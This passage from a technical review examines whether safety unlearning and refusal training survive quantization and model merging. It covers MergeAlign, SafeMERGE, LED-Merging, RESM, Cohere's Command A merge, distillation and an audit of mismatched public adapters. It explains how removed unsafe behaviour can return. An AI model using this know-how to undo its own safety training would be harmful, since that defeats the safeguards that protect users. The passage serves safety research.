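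Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a deeper cause in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They plotted the loss around an unlearned model and found that forgetting held only in a narrow region with steep sides, while the model kept its other knowledge across a much flatter region. A small change to the weights in any of many directions can therefore undo the forgetting and leave the other knowledge intact. They report that the average knowledge retained from the news articles rose from 13% before 4-bit rounding to 54% after it. The scores for their starting models are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

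A rough calculation suggests that the steepness matters. A small change can survive rounding if the weight was already close to the edge of an interval. If weights are spread evenly between the edges, a change of 3 with a step of 25 moves 12% of them over an edge, and each of those moves by a full 25. Rounding therefore deletes 88% of the changes and enlarges the rest about eightfold, much as DARE does with a drop rate of 0.88. In a linear model, DARE is nearly harmless to a removal spread thinly over many weights, and these unlearning methods tend to spread their removals that way. So the deleted changes probably don't explain all the damage, and curvature must account for some of it.

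### Making unlearning survive rounding

Most of the proposed remedies make the unlearning delta larger, concentrate it in fewer places, or move the model to a flatter region. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with a penalty, this cut the Harry Potter score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

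Abitante and colleagues trained adapters instead of the full weights, because adapters tolerate much higher learning rates. Training an adapter with gradient ascent and a penalty removed the model's knowledge of the novels as well as its memory of their wording. The scores for both were still close to zero after the model was quantized to 4 bits. On the news articles, gradient ascent removed little even before quantization, with either adapters or full fine-tuning.

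Wang and colleagues rounded the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model learned to forget despite the rounding, and updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With these changes, a 4-bit model unlearned by gradient ascent with a penalty scored 22.2 for wording and 33.0 for knowledge on the news articles, compared with 33.8 and 50.9 without them. A model that had never seen the articles scored 20.8 and 33.1 at full precision, so by these measures the removal was about as good as possible.

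Concentrating the changes in a few layers is not enough by itself. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) updated a small set of layers that affected the unwanted material strongly and other material weakly. The original model scored 58.0 on reproducing a set of facts. The unlearned model scored 12.4 at full precision and 24.4 at 4 bits, so the removal mostly held, but the score nearly doubled. The earlier remedy by Zhang and colleagues, combined with NPO, did about as well at 4 bits (24.2) but preserved slightly less of the other knowledge.

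### How far rounding resembles merging

Rounding and merging both produce weights that nobody has tested. If forgetting holds only in a narrow region of weight space, either operation can move the model out of it. But some merges resemble rounding more closely than others.

Trimming is the closest match to rounding. Rounding tends to erase weight changes that are small compared with the step size, while trimming erases those that are small compared with the branch's other changes. Random dropping can also do serious damage when a branch's changes are small. When Choudhary and colleagues trained their refusal branch on fewer examples, the share of weight changes above 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, and merging with DARE followed by TIES then lost nearly all of the added refusals. This shows that behaviour learned through small weight changes can be fragile, but it doesn't show unsafe behaviour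 returning after every branch had removed it, because only one branch had learned to refuse.

Scaling is a looser match. Halving a delta moves the model straight back toward its ancestor, along a path where unlearning often has a threshold, while rounding shifts all the weights in many directions, including weights that unlearning never touched. A removal could therefore survive one and not the other. For example, the image model that had "forgotten" airplanes stayed that way with only half of its delta, but nobody tested it after rounding.

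Averaging differs from quantization when two branches have made the same change. Rounding can erase the change in both branches, but averaging keeps all of it, because half of one copy plus half of the other makes a whole. The quantization results therefore overstate the danger of averaging two similar removals. They are a better guide when the removals differ, because the average then contains only half of each.

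Compressing a merged model combines the risks of merging and rounding. If two branches' deltas are perpendicular and equally long, their average is about 0.71 times as long as either, since √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71. The merged model's changes are therefore smaller relative to the rounding step, so a removal that survives both rounding in each branch and merging at full precision could still fail when the merged model is rounded.

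## Experiments on keeping safety through a merge

Researchers have tested several ways to stop a merge from weakening refusals, besides using safety data to choose the coefficients. All of them need a model that already refuses harmful requests. The merged model can inherit those refusals because the safe model is one of the inputs. The methods differ in whether the safe model is the ancestor, one of the branches, or an extra model used for repairs.

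### Averaging with a safe ancestor

Many companies fine-tune a public model that already refuses harmful requests so that it can do a particular task. This can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* restores the refusals by taking a weighted average of the fine-tuned model and the original model.

Hu and colleagues blended assistants with their base models in nearly the same way and lost much of the assistants' safety, because the safety training was in the delta. Here the ancestor is safe and the delta contains the damage, so shrinking the delta restores safety. In the linear toy model, if the ancestor has an unsafe score of −2 and fine-tuning raises it by 3, to 1, an equal average of the ancestor and the fine-tuned model scores −0.5, and the merged model declines again.

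The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on reasoning, medical advice, code and software tool use. They chose the coefficient by task performance, so they needed no safety data. The merged models' rate of harmful answers was often about as low as the aligned ancestor's, and they did the task at least as well as the fine-tuned models. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, helped only a little.

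*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of this method as a baseline for its own. The variant adds half of the aligned model's weights to the fine-tuned model's instead of averaging the two, so the test isn't an exact replication. On models fine-tuned for school maths, it cut harmful answers from 27.8% to 9.5% for Llama 2 and from 22.1% to 17.7% for Qwen2.5. It also lowered Qwen2.5's maths accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7%, a much larger drop than the original results suggest.

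The method takes almost no compute, but it only works if the ancestor is safe. In the nerve-agent example, the ancestor gives the instructions, so averaging with it would partly undo both teams' work to remove that behaviour.

### MergeAlign: adding an alignment delta in full

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, merged two branches trained from Llama-3-8B, an ancestor with no safety training. One branch was an expert in medicine or finance, and the other was Meta's general assistant. Their method, MergeAlign, is task arithmetic with both coefficients set to 1.

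The table shows average scores in the expert's subject and the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from BeaverTails. For comparison, the researchers applied ORPO, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, to the experts.

| Model | Medicine, subject score | Medicine, safe replies | Finance, subject score | Finance, safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61.4 | 67.8% | 74.5 | 79.7% |
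| Aligned assistant | 58.1 | 99.3% | 70.8 | 99.3% |
| Expert trained further with ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5% | 74.1 | 83.7% |
| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5% | 73.2 | 96.3% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7% | 74.1 | 99.7% |

MergeAlign made the experts as safe as the assistant and left their average scores almost unchanged. Reducing the coefficients below 1 made the results worse, as one would expect if it diluted the two deltas. Some individual scores changed more than the averages, falling from 74.4 to 67.6 on one set of financial questions and rising from 65.6 to 74.3 on another.

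The method needs no new training if a suitable assistant already exists. Its main weakness is that the results depend on the expert model. With Qwen2.5 models, MergeAlign made a code expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it reduced the safety and maths skills of a maths expert. Thakkar and colleagues used a nearly perfectly safe assistant in their main tests, and they did not check whether the merged models refused harmless requests.

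### SafeMERGE: repairing only the layers that drifted

Merging whole models can dilute the new skill along with the damage. Djuhera and colleagues therefore merge only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have moved away from safe behaviour. Their method, SafeMERGE, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an aligned model for the task with adapters. This gives a delta, Δ(task), for each layer.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the aligned model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. This gives Δ(safe).
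3. In each layer, subtract the weights of the original base model from those of the aligned model. The result, V, is the change that alignment training made there. Then calculate ρ = cos(Δ(task), VVᵀΔ(task)).
4. Where ρ is below a threshold, replace Δ(task) with α·Δ(task) + (1 − α)·Δ(safe). Leave the other layers alone.

Multiplying the task delta by VVᵀ keeps only the part that lies in directions alignment training also used. Suppose alignment changed a layer in only one direction, and the task delta has length 1, with 0.6 along that direction and 0.8 perpendicular to it. Then ρ is 0.6. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and a threshold of 0.7 would mark this layer for merging because its ρ is lower.

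The test cannot distinguish a task delta from its opposite, because reversing the delta's sign reverses both inputs to the cosine and leaves ρ unchanged. A delta of −V, which would exactly undo the alignment training in that layer, therefore gets the same score as V. A low score identifies only changes perpendicular to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues say it also identifies opposed ones.

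The method still worked well in the experiments. The table shows results for models fine-tuned on school maths, with harmful answers measured on the DirectHarm prompt set.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy: fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
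| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

Three of the four repaired models were safer than the aligned models they came from. This is possible because the extra safe model was safer than those aligned models. The repair changed 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama 2 and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models. The choice of layers matters. When the researchers chose them by how far the weights had moved instead of by cosine, Llama 3.1's maths accuracy fell to 42.1% and its harmful answers fell only to 17.4%.

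A simpler alternative is to mix safety examples into the task training. With 2,500 examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the prompts, the same as with SafeMERGE, but the other three models still did so for 12.5% to 13.7%. SafeMERGE's own safety training worked best with 500 or 1,000 examples, and a team can reuse the resulting safe model for other tasks. The merging can run on an ordinary processor.

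The recipe is less reliable with other ways of merging the chosen layers. DARE gave much the same results as averaging, but TIES usually pushed task performance back towards the original model's. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the test prompts, but for Llama 3.1 they repeated the tuning on a fifth of the data and got similar results on the rest, which makes overfitting less of a worry. They did not test prompts designed to get around refusals.

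### LED-Merging: giving each branch its own weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to prevent interference by letting each branch change a separate set of weights. They call the units "neurons", but the calculation selects individual weights. The method has three steps, followed by an ordinary addition of the deltas:

1. Locate: for each branch, take sample questions and answers for its task. Score every weight by its value times the gradient of the loss, ignoring sign, in both the branch and the ancestor. The score estimates how much the loss depends on that weight.
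2. Elect: keep the weights that rank near the top in both models.
3. Disjoin: remove any weight that more than one branch elected.

The merge then applies each branch's changes only to the weights left in its own set. All other weights stay at the ancestor's values.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B as the ancestor, Meta's assistant as the safe branch, and public models for code and maths as the specialists. Attack success is the share of harmful HarmBench requests that a model complied with. Model Stock averages models using coefficients set from their geometry.

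| Model | Attack success, assistant and code | Attack success, assistant and maths | School maths accuracy, assistant and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 21.50% | 21.50% | 81.05% |
| Specialist alone | 61.25% | 42.00% | 79.00% |
| Task arithmetic | 38.00% | 26.50% | 54.59% |
| TIES | 45.00% | 35.75% | 55.37% |
| Model Stock | 17.25% | 36.00% | 59.67% |
| LED-Merging | 14.75% | 21.00% | 49.89% |

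The merge with the code model complied with fewer harmful requests than either parent, and it solved 47.2% of a set of Python problems, compared with 33.6% for the code specialist. But Model Stock did almost as well, complying with 17.25% of harmful requests and solving 47.0% of the Python problems.

The merge with the maths model is much less useful. LED-Merging scored about 5 points lower in maths than task arithmetic or TIES. Every merge was also far worse at maths than the assistant alone, which was already as safe on HarmBench as the best of them, so there would be no reason to use the merged model for school maths. With Mistral-7B, the LED merge was no real improvement on the assistant either. It scored 50.3% on this test, compared with 50.2% for the assistant alone and 75.4% for the maths specialist.

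In the Mistral experiments, the loss came from the step that separates the branches. Adding that step lowered attack success from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also lowered maths accuracy from 72.9% to 50.3%, removing most of the model's maths advantage. Ma and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety overlapped substantially with those for maths and code, so keeping the sets apart means discarding changes that both branches need.

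MergeAlign uses the same formula as task arithmetic, so these results also test it indirectly. Ma and colleagues tried task-arithmetic coefficients between 0.5 and 1, and merging the assistant with the code model still raised attack success from 21.5% to 38.0%. MergeAlign's near-perfect safety scores may therefore depend on the particular experts it merged and on an easier set of harmful prompts.

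LED-Merging needs no further training, but it needs example data for every task, including safety, and enough computing power to calculate gradients. The researchers also searched for the best share of weights to keep, and the balance between safety and maths depended heavily on that share.

### Mixing training data or merging models

A company that wants several kinds of good behaviour can also train one model on all the data at once instead of merging. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already had some safety training. They trained these models on ten public datasets using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

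For merging, they sorted the datasets into five groups by the qualities the annotators had judged, trained one branch on each group and combined the five branches. For data mixing, they trained a single model on a blend of the datasets. They chose the blend using rules of thumb, a model that scores answers, or Hummer, a method that measures how much the datasets conflict.

They also introduced a new merging method, RESM (reweighting-enhanced task singular merging). In each layer, it works as follows:

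1. Split each branch's delta into components by singular value decomposition.
2. Adjust the components so that those of different branches are perpendicular.
3. Weight each branch by its share of unusually large changes, meaning those more than three standard deviations above the average for their row of the matrix.
4. Keep d·(0.2 + 0.6Ω) of the components and add them to the ancestor, where d is the size of the layer and Ω is the share of its weights that changed by less than 0.1.

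If two branches have large changes totalling 8 and 2, their merging weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A branch that removed a behaviour through many small changes could therefore have very little influence on the merged model. The last step may also adapt less than intended. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes a parameter by more than 0.002. The formula therefore treats almost every parameter as unchanged and keeps about 80% of the components in every layer.

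Yang and colleagues summarised each model by its average relative gain over the original assistant in the three qualities. On Llama 3, the merging method RESM gained 14.97% and the best data mixture, Hummer, gained 10.16%. On Mistral, the gains were 3.36% and 1.53%. Merging did better on this measure, but the measure is misleading about safety because its harmlessness score averages the share of harmful prompts that get safe replies and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers.

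| Model | Llama 3, safe replies | Llama 3, harmless prompts answered | Mistral, safe replies | Mistral, harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 91.2% | 27.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Hummer data mixture | 92.1% | 50.1% | 81.9% | 75.3% |
| Simple average of the branches | 91.7% | 41.5% | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| TIES | 89.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| RESM | 89.9% | 69.3% | 84.3% | 80.3% |

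On Llama 3, all of RESM's gain in harmlessness, about three quarters of its total gain, came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Its replies to harmful prompts became slightly less safe, while Hummer and even a simple average kept them safer. Hummer also did slightly better on the helpfulness tests. On Mistral, which started out less safe, RESM did better than Hummer on both harmlessness tests. So merging can balance these qualities better than mixing data, but the results don't show that it is generally better at preventing harmful answers. Merging also requires training five models instead of one.

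This experiment comes closer than the others to a merge of several safe branches. On Llama 3, each of the five branches gave safe replies to at least 89.8% of the harmful prompts. Three merging methods produced models that scored below all five branches, with the lowest at 88.0%. The drop could mean that unsafe behaviour every branch avoided has partly returned, but the largest gap is only about 34 of 1,817 prompts and could be noise. The totals also don't show whether any merged model gave a harmful reply to a prompt that all five branches had answered safely.

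### Comparing the remedies

The last column of the table gives a re-test by another research group where one is known.

| Remedy | Safe model or data needed | Safe models in the tests | Outside re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the aligned ancestor | A safe ancestor | One, the ancestor | A variant, by Djuhera and colleagues |
| MergeAlign | A safe branch from the same ancestor | One branch | Similar merges, by Ma and colleagues |
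| SafeMERGE | Aligned and base models, plus safety examples | The ancestor and one extra model | Not known |
| LED-Merging | A safe branch and safety examples | Usually one branch | Not known |
| RESM | Preference data for each branch | An aligned ancestor and five branches | Not known |

MergeAlign addresses dilution most directly, because it applies the safe branch's delta in full. LED-Merging can also preserve the removal of an unsafe behaviour when only one branch removed it, as long as that branch's important weights don't overlap with another branch's. SafeMERGE and averaging with the ancestor solve a slightly different problem, in which fine-tuning has damaged a model that used to be safe.

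None of these experiments merged two branches that had each removed a behaviour of the ancestor, so none tested a remedy for reintroduction. Some of the methods could even cause it. Suppose two branches each lower the unsafe score from 4 to −2 by changing four weights, with each change subtracting 1.5, and three of the changes are the same in both branches. LED-Merging returns the three shared weights to the ancestor's values and keeps the one remaining change from each branch. The merged score is 4 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the behaviour returns, whereas a plain average would score −2. NegMerge instead keeps only the changes on which the branches agree, which suits two removals of the same behaviour much better.

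RESM has a related problem. If two deltas each have one component and are nearly identical, making them perpendicular turns each away from the change they share. With equal weights, the merge then keeps only half of that change and adds a stray component of the same size. A plain average would have kept the shared change in full. MergeAlign can instead overshoot when it adds two identical removals.

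SafeMERGE could in principle repair a merged model after the behaviour has returned, perhaps using one of the branches as the safe model. But in the published tests, the safe delta had a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3 in about half of the layers. That was enough to restore refusals that the ancestor already had, but would probably be too little to suppress a behaviour that the ancestor shows.

The most promising way to prevent reintroduction is to remove the behaviour before the teams make their branches. The removal is then part of W₀, which the merging formulas include in full, so the merge does not have to rebuild it from two deltas. Yang and colleagues got encouraging results with Llama 3. Their ancestor model gave safe replies to 91.2% of harmful prompts, and across 13 ways of merging the five branches the figure stayed between 88.0% and 92.2%. The teams' later training could still weaken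 the removal, so each branch would need testing too. A company that receives finished branches from outside cannot remove the behaviour beforehand, and may have to train the merged model further instead.

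## Observations of a production model and of public adapters

*Command A* (Cohere, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of merging in a released model. It describes a 111-billion-parameter model, also called Command A, from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere trained the merged model further before releasing it. One of the branches was a safety expert, so the account is closely related to the nerve-agent question, but it omits the numbers needed to answer it.

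### How Cohere merged Command A

Cohere alternated between training one model and training several in parallel:

1. It trained one model to follow instructions.
2. Separate teams fine-tuned six copies of that model as experts in code, safety, maths, many languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general use with long texts.
3. It combined the six by linear merging.
4. It trained six new experts from the merged model, this time with preference training or reinforcement learning, and merged those too.
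5. It trained the second merged model further, a phase it calls polishing.

The engineers chose the merge coefficients by hand, through trial and error. Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved the model in that expert's domain. But the coefficients have to sum to one, so the other experts' coefficients fell, and Cohere found the resulting drops in performance much harder to predict. SLERP and task arithmetic did not significantly improve on plain averaging.

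On average, the merged model scored 1.8% lower than the experts, and the great majority of its scores were within 2.5% of the best expert's. Merging was also very stable in a model this large. Big changes to the coefficients changed performance in a domain by only 2% to 3%, and very few of the candidate merges failed badly at anything.

An average can hide large changes, though. Cohere published separate scores for the code expert and the finished model:

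| Coding test | Code expert | Command A |
|---|---|---|
| Six programming languages, average | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| Java | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| JavaScript | 79.9 | 64.6 |
| Translating COBOL into Python | 64.6 | 55.7 |

The average score fell by 1.3 points, while the JavaScript score fell by 15.3 and the Java score rose by 9.8. The finished model had also been polished, which may have caused some of these changes. Still, if a skill as common as JavaScript can fall this much while the average barely changes, so can refusal of one kind of dangerous request.

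### Collisions between experts

Sometimes one expert made the merged model worse in another expert's domain, which Cohere calls a collision. To find collisions, the engineers built "leave-one-out" merges, which combine all the experts except one. If the model gets better at refusing harmful requests when the maths expert is left out, the maths expert is probably causing the collision.

This test can mislead when only one expert removes the behaviour. With six equal coefficients, the safety expert has a weight of 16.7%. Leaving out any other expert raises that to 20%, so refusals may improve simply because the safety expert has more weight. An improvement would point to a collision only if it were much larger than in the other leave-one-out merges.

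Cohere dealt with collisions by adding a small amount of data from other domains to each expert's training. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data could also cause collisions, and using the strongest reasoning experts sometimes made the merge worse. The engineers concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

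Training every expert on some of the same refusals should also help removals of unsafe behaviour survive merging, because averaging preserves changes that the branches share. Cohere doesn't specify whether the data it added to every expert's training included refusals, although the multilingual expert did train on safety examples.

Cohere also used merging to restore abilities that training had damaged. Experts trained on short texts got worse at handling long ones. Merging such an expert with the model it came from recovered a significant part of the lost ability and kept the new skill. Dilution was useful here, but the same step could also bring back a dangerous ability.

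### Polishing and the missing safety scores

Cohere polished the model after merging to repair damage from the merge and to bring the model closer to what people prefer. First, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a second model scored them, and Cohere trained the first model on the highest-scoring answer. Cohere then alternated between training on pairs of better and worse answers and reinforcement learning on new answers.

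Cohere writes that "the biggest impact on our model's ability to respond safely and helpfully" came from the polishing phase. To support the claim about helpfulness, it reports that human raters' preference for the model over OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 43.2% before polishing to 50.4% after it on general tasks, and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code.

No such comparison exists for safety, because Cohere gives safety scores only for the finished model. It gives none for the safety expert, either merged model, or the model just before polishing. The finished model replied safely to 70.4% of prompts designed to draw out harmful content, averaged over five categories. The rate ranged from 61.2% for self-harm to 89.7% for violence and hate.

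Command A is not evidence either way on whether refusals survive merging, because the polished model's 70.4% could follow a merge that did serious damage or one that did almost none. The safety expert might have scored 90% and the merge 50%, in which case polishing repaired about half of the damage. Or the expert might have scored 60% and the merge 59%, in which case merging did almost no harm.

Light training after a merge seems to repair skills easily. A small number of steps, at a tenth to a twentieth of the usual learning rate, brought many scores back to the experts' level or above. Refusals might recover just as easily, provided the training data include requests the model should refuse.

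### Merging and its replacements at other developers

According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the model's developers trained one expert in science and maths, one in coding and one in tool use, then merged them into a single released model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an in-house model that a company built by merging three experts in two stages with SLERP. The company had first tried training one model on several domains at once, but this consistently made it worse at following instructions.

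In 2026, however, many developers switched to distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the experts. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes a "see-saw effect", where improving one domain degrades another, to merging, and describes distilling five experts instead. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven experts, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports using twelve. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling an expert in agentic tasks together with one trained for helpfulness and safety.

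In the version these developers use, the student writes a reply and the expert for that subject rates each word of it. One model that *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) describes, MiMo-V2-Flash, gets a reward based on

log(expert's probability for the word / student's probability for the word)

Suppose the student starts its reply to the nerve-agent question with "Sure". The student assigns that word a probability of 60%, while the safety expert assigns it 1%. The reward is ln(0.01/0.60) ≈ −4.1, so training makes that opening much less likely.

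Distillation never adds the experts' deltas together, so it avoids the arithmetic that dilutes or cancels removals. But the student learns only from the prompts it gets, and in Motif 3 it starts as a general model, not as one of the experts. If its ancestor explains nerve agents and no prompt comes near the subject, the student may go on explaining them even though every expert declines. It also matters which expert rates the reply, since a dangerous request that looks like chemistry homework may go to the science expert.

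Merging is still in use. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) found that it takes almost no compute once the experts exist, whereas distillation took the most of the three methods compared. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) calls merging's gains on large language models "less reliable" but still uses a merge as the starting point for distillation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) keeps most of each expert as a separate module inside a larger model and averages only the shared layers, with little or no measurable loss in each expert's domain. If the removal of an unsafe behaviour depends on changes to those shared layers, averaging could still weaken it.

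### Merging models found in the wild

Unlike companies such as Cohere, people who merge public models don't control how the branches were trained, and those branches may have been trained for conflicting aims. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata studied such merges in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, they collected 12 public fine-tuned versions, merged random selections of 2 to 12 of them with six methods, and ran 16 standard benchmarks on the merged models.

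Only 12 of the 48 fine-tuned versions beat their own ancestor on average. Task arithmetic still produced an improvement in every merge of six or more models, but the gain averaged only about one point in merges of twelve. Two methods that rework the deltas' main directions moved the weights much further from the ancestor, and their merges of twelve models scored on average 2.4 and 5.4 points below it.

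Hitit and colleagues attribute task arithmetic's success to keeping the merged model close to the ancestor. That closeness is reassuring only if the ancestor is safe. None of the 16 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### An audit of public adapters

Merging public adapters carries a more basic risk, which is that an adapter may not belong to the model at all. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched a public hub for adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and drew a random sample of 40 for each. An adapter passed their audit if it met two conditions:

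- its settings file named exactly the model they had searched for as its ancestor
- its delta was large enough to have a real effect.

Only 6 of the 80 adapters (7.5%) passed, all of them for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were listed with a different ancestor and 11 had a delta close to zero. Of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded, 26 were for another model, mostly an earlier version of the intended one. Samples for three other models had pass rates of 7.5% to 12.5%.

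The 92.5% figure describes what happens to someone who searches for adapters by a model's name and uses whatever comes up. It does not mean that 92.5% of public adapters are broken, since many of the mismatched ones probably work well on the model they were made for.

Aharon and colleagues measured the damage by adding adapters in full to Llama 3.1. Without adapters, the model solved 70.7% of a set of school maths problems and 62.8% of a set of coding problems. One of the two defective adapters had almost no delta. The other adapter's hub page presented it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its settings file listed Llama 3.

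| Adapters added | Loss in maths (points) | Loss in coding (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Four that passed the audit | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| The same four and the nearly empty one | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| The same four and the one for Llama 3 | 32.7 | 21.9 |
| Two of the four and both defective ones | 21.7 | 22.6 |

Replacing two good adapters with the two defective ones raised the loss in maths from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Nearly all of the increase came from the adapter for Llama 3, because the other was nearly empty and had almost no effect.

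A delta is a list of changes to particular numbers, and it makes sense only together with the numbers it was computed from. If W₀ is the right ancestor and V₀ the wrong one, then

V₀ + Δ₁ = W₁ + (V₀ − W₀)

so the result is the fine-tuned model plus the entire difference between the two ancestors. When that difference is small, the adapter may still work. When it is large, the delta changes weights that now do something else.

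In the toy model whose unsafe score is a · b, a delta that removes the unsafe behaviour from one ancestor can create it in another. The original ancestor has a = b = 1, and a delta of (−1, 0) removes the behaviour by setting a to zero. A different ancestor with a = 0 and b = −1 scores 0 and is safe, but adding the same delta to it gives a = b = −1, which scores 1.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the wrong ancestor. The Llama 3 adapter's delta was also nearly three times as large as the largest delta among the good adapters, and Aharon and colleagues do not report how well the adapter works on Llama 3. Some of the damage may come from the delta's size, or from an adapter that works poorly even on Llama 3.

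A quick trial would not have exposed the problem. On ten short prompts, the model with the Llama 3 adapter predicted the same next word as the original model eight times, as often as with the good code adapter. Comparing the ancestor's name in the settings file revealed the problem immediately.

The audit measured capability, not safety. Aharon and colleagues treat harmful adapters that pass both checks as a separate problem. Even so, mismatched ancestors could plausibly bring unsafe behaviour back. Suppose two teams each remove the nerve-agent answers with an adapter for an older version of a model, and both pass their tests on that version. If an engineer merges both adapters into the newer version, both removals may fail because they were made for the older version's weights. Nobody seems to have tested this.

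Merging adapters at reduced strength, the usual way to protect skills, could also weaken a removal. Adding the four good adapters at half strength brought maths accuracy back to 70.5%, almost the original level, but would halve a removal that only one of them contained. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best coefficients for maths, they found that the maths adapter itself should have a coefficient of −0.5. If that adapter had also contained refusal training, the merge would have subtracted half of it.

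### What these observations say about frequency

The audit roughly estimates how often one kind of faulty adapter occurs. It doesn't estimate the share of merges that go wrong, since nobody knows how often people merge mismatched adapters, or how often they notice the problem and discard the result. The hub's search ranking also influenced which adapters could enter the sample.

Production models provide even less evidence of how often unsafe behaviour returns, because developers release the merges that worked. Cohere tried many combinations of coefficients and kept the best. Even if it had tested both of its main merges and found every removal intact, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. At that rate, two merges would both succeed about 5% of the time.

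Shen and colleagues could repeat more than 100,000 merges of Java programs because the projects' histories contained the ancestor, both branches and the developers' tests. A similar count for language models would need the ancestor and branches of many merges, with refusal tests for every version. Cohere could supply one case by publishing the safety scores of its instruction-following model, its six experts and the first merge.
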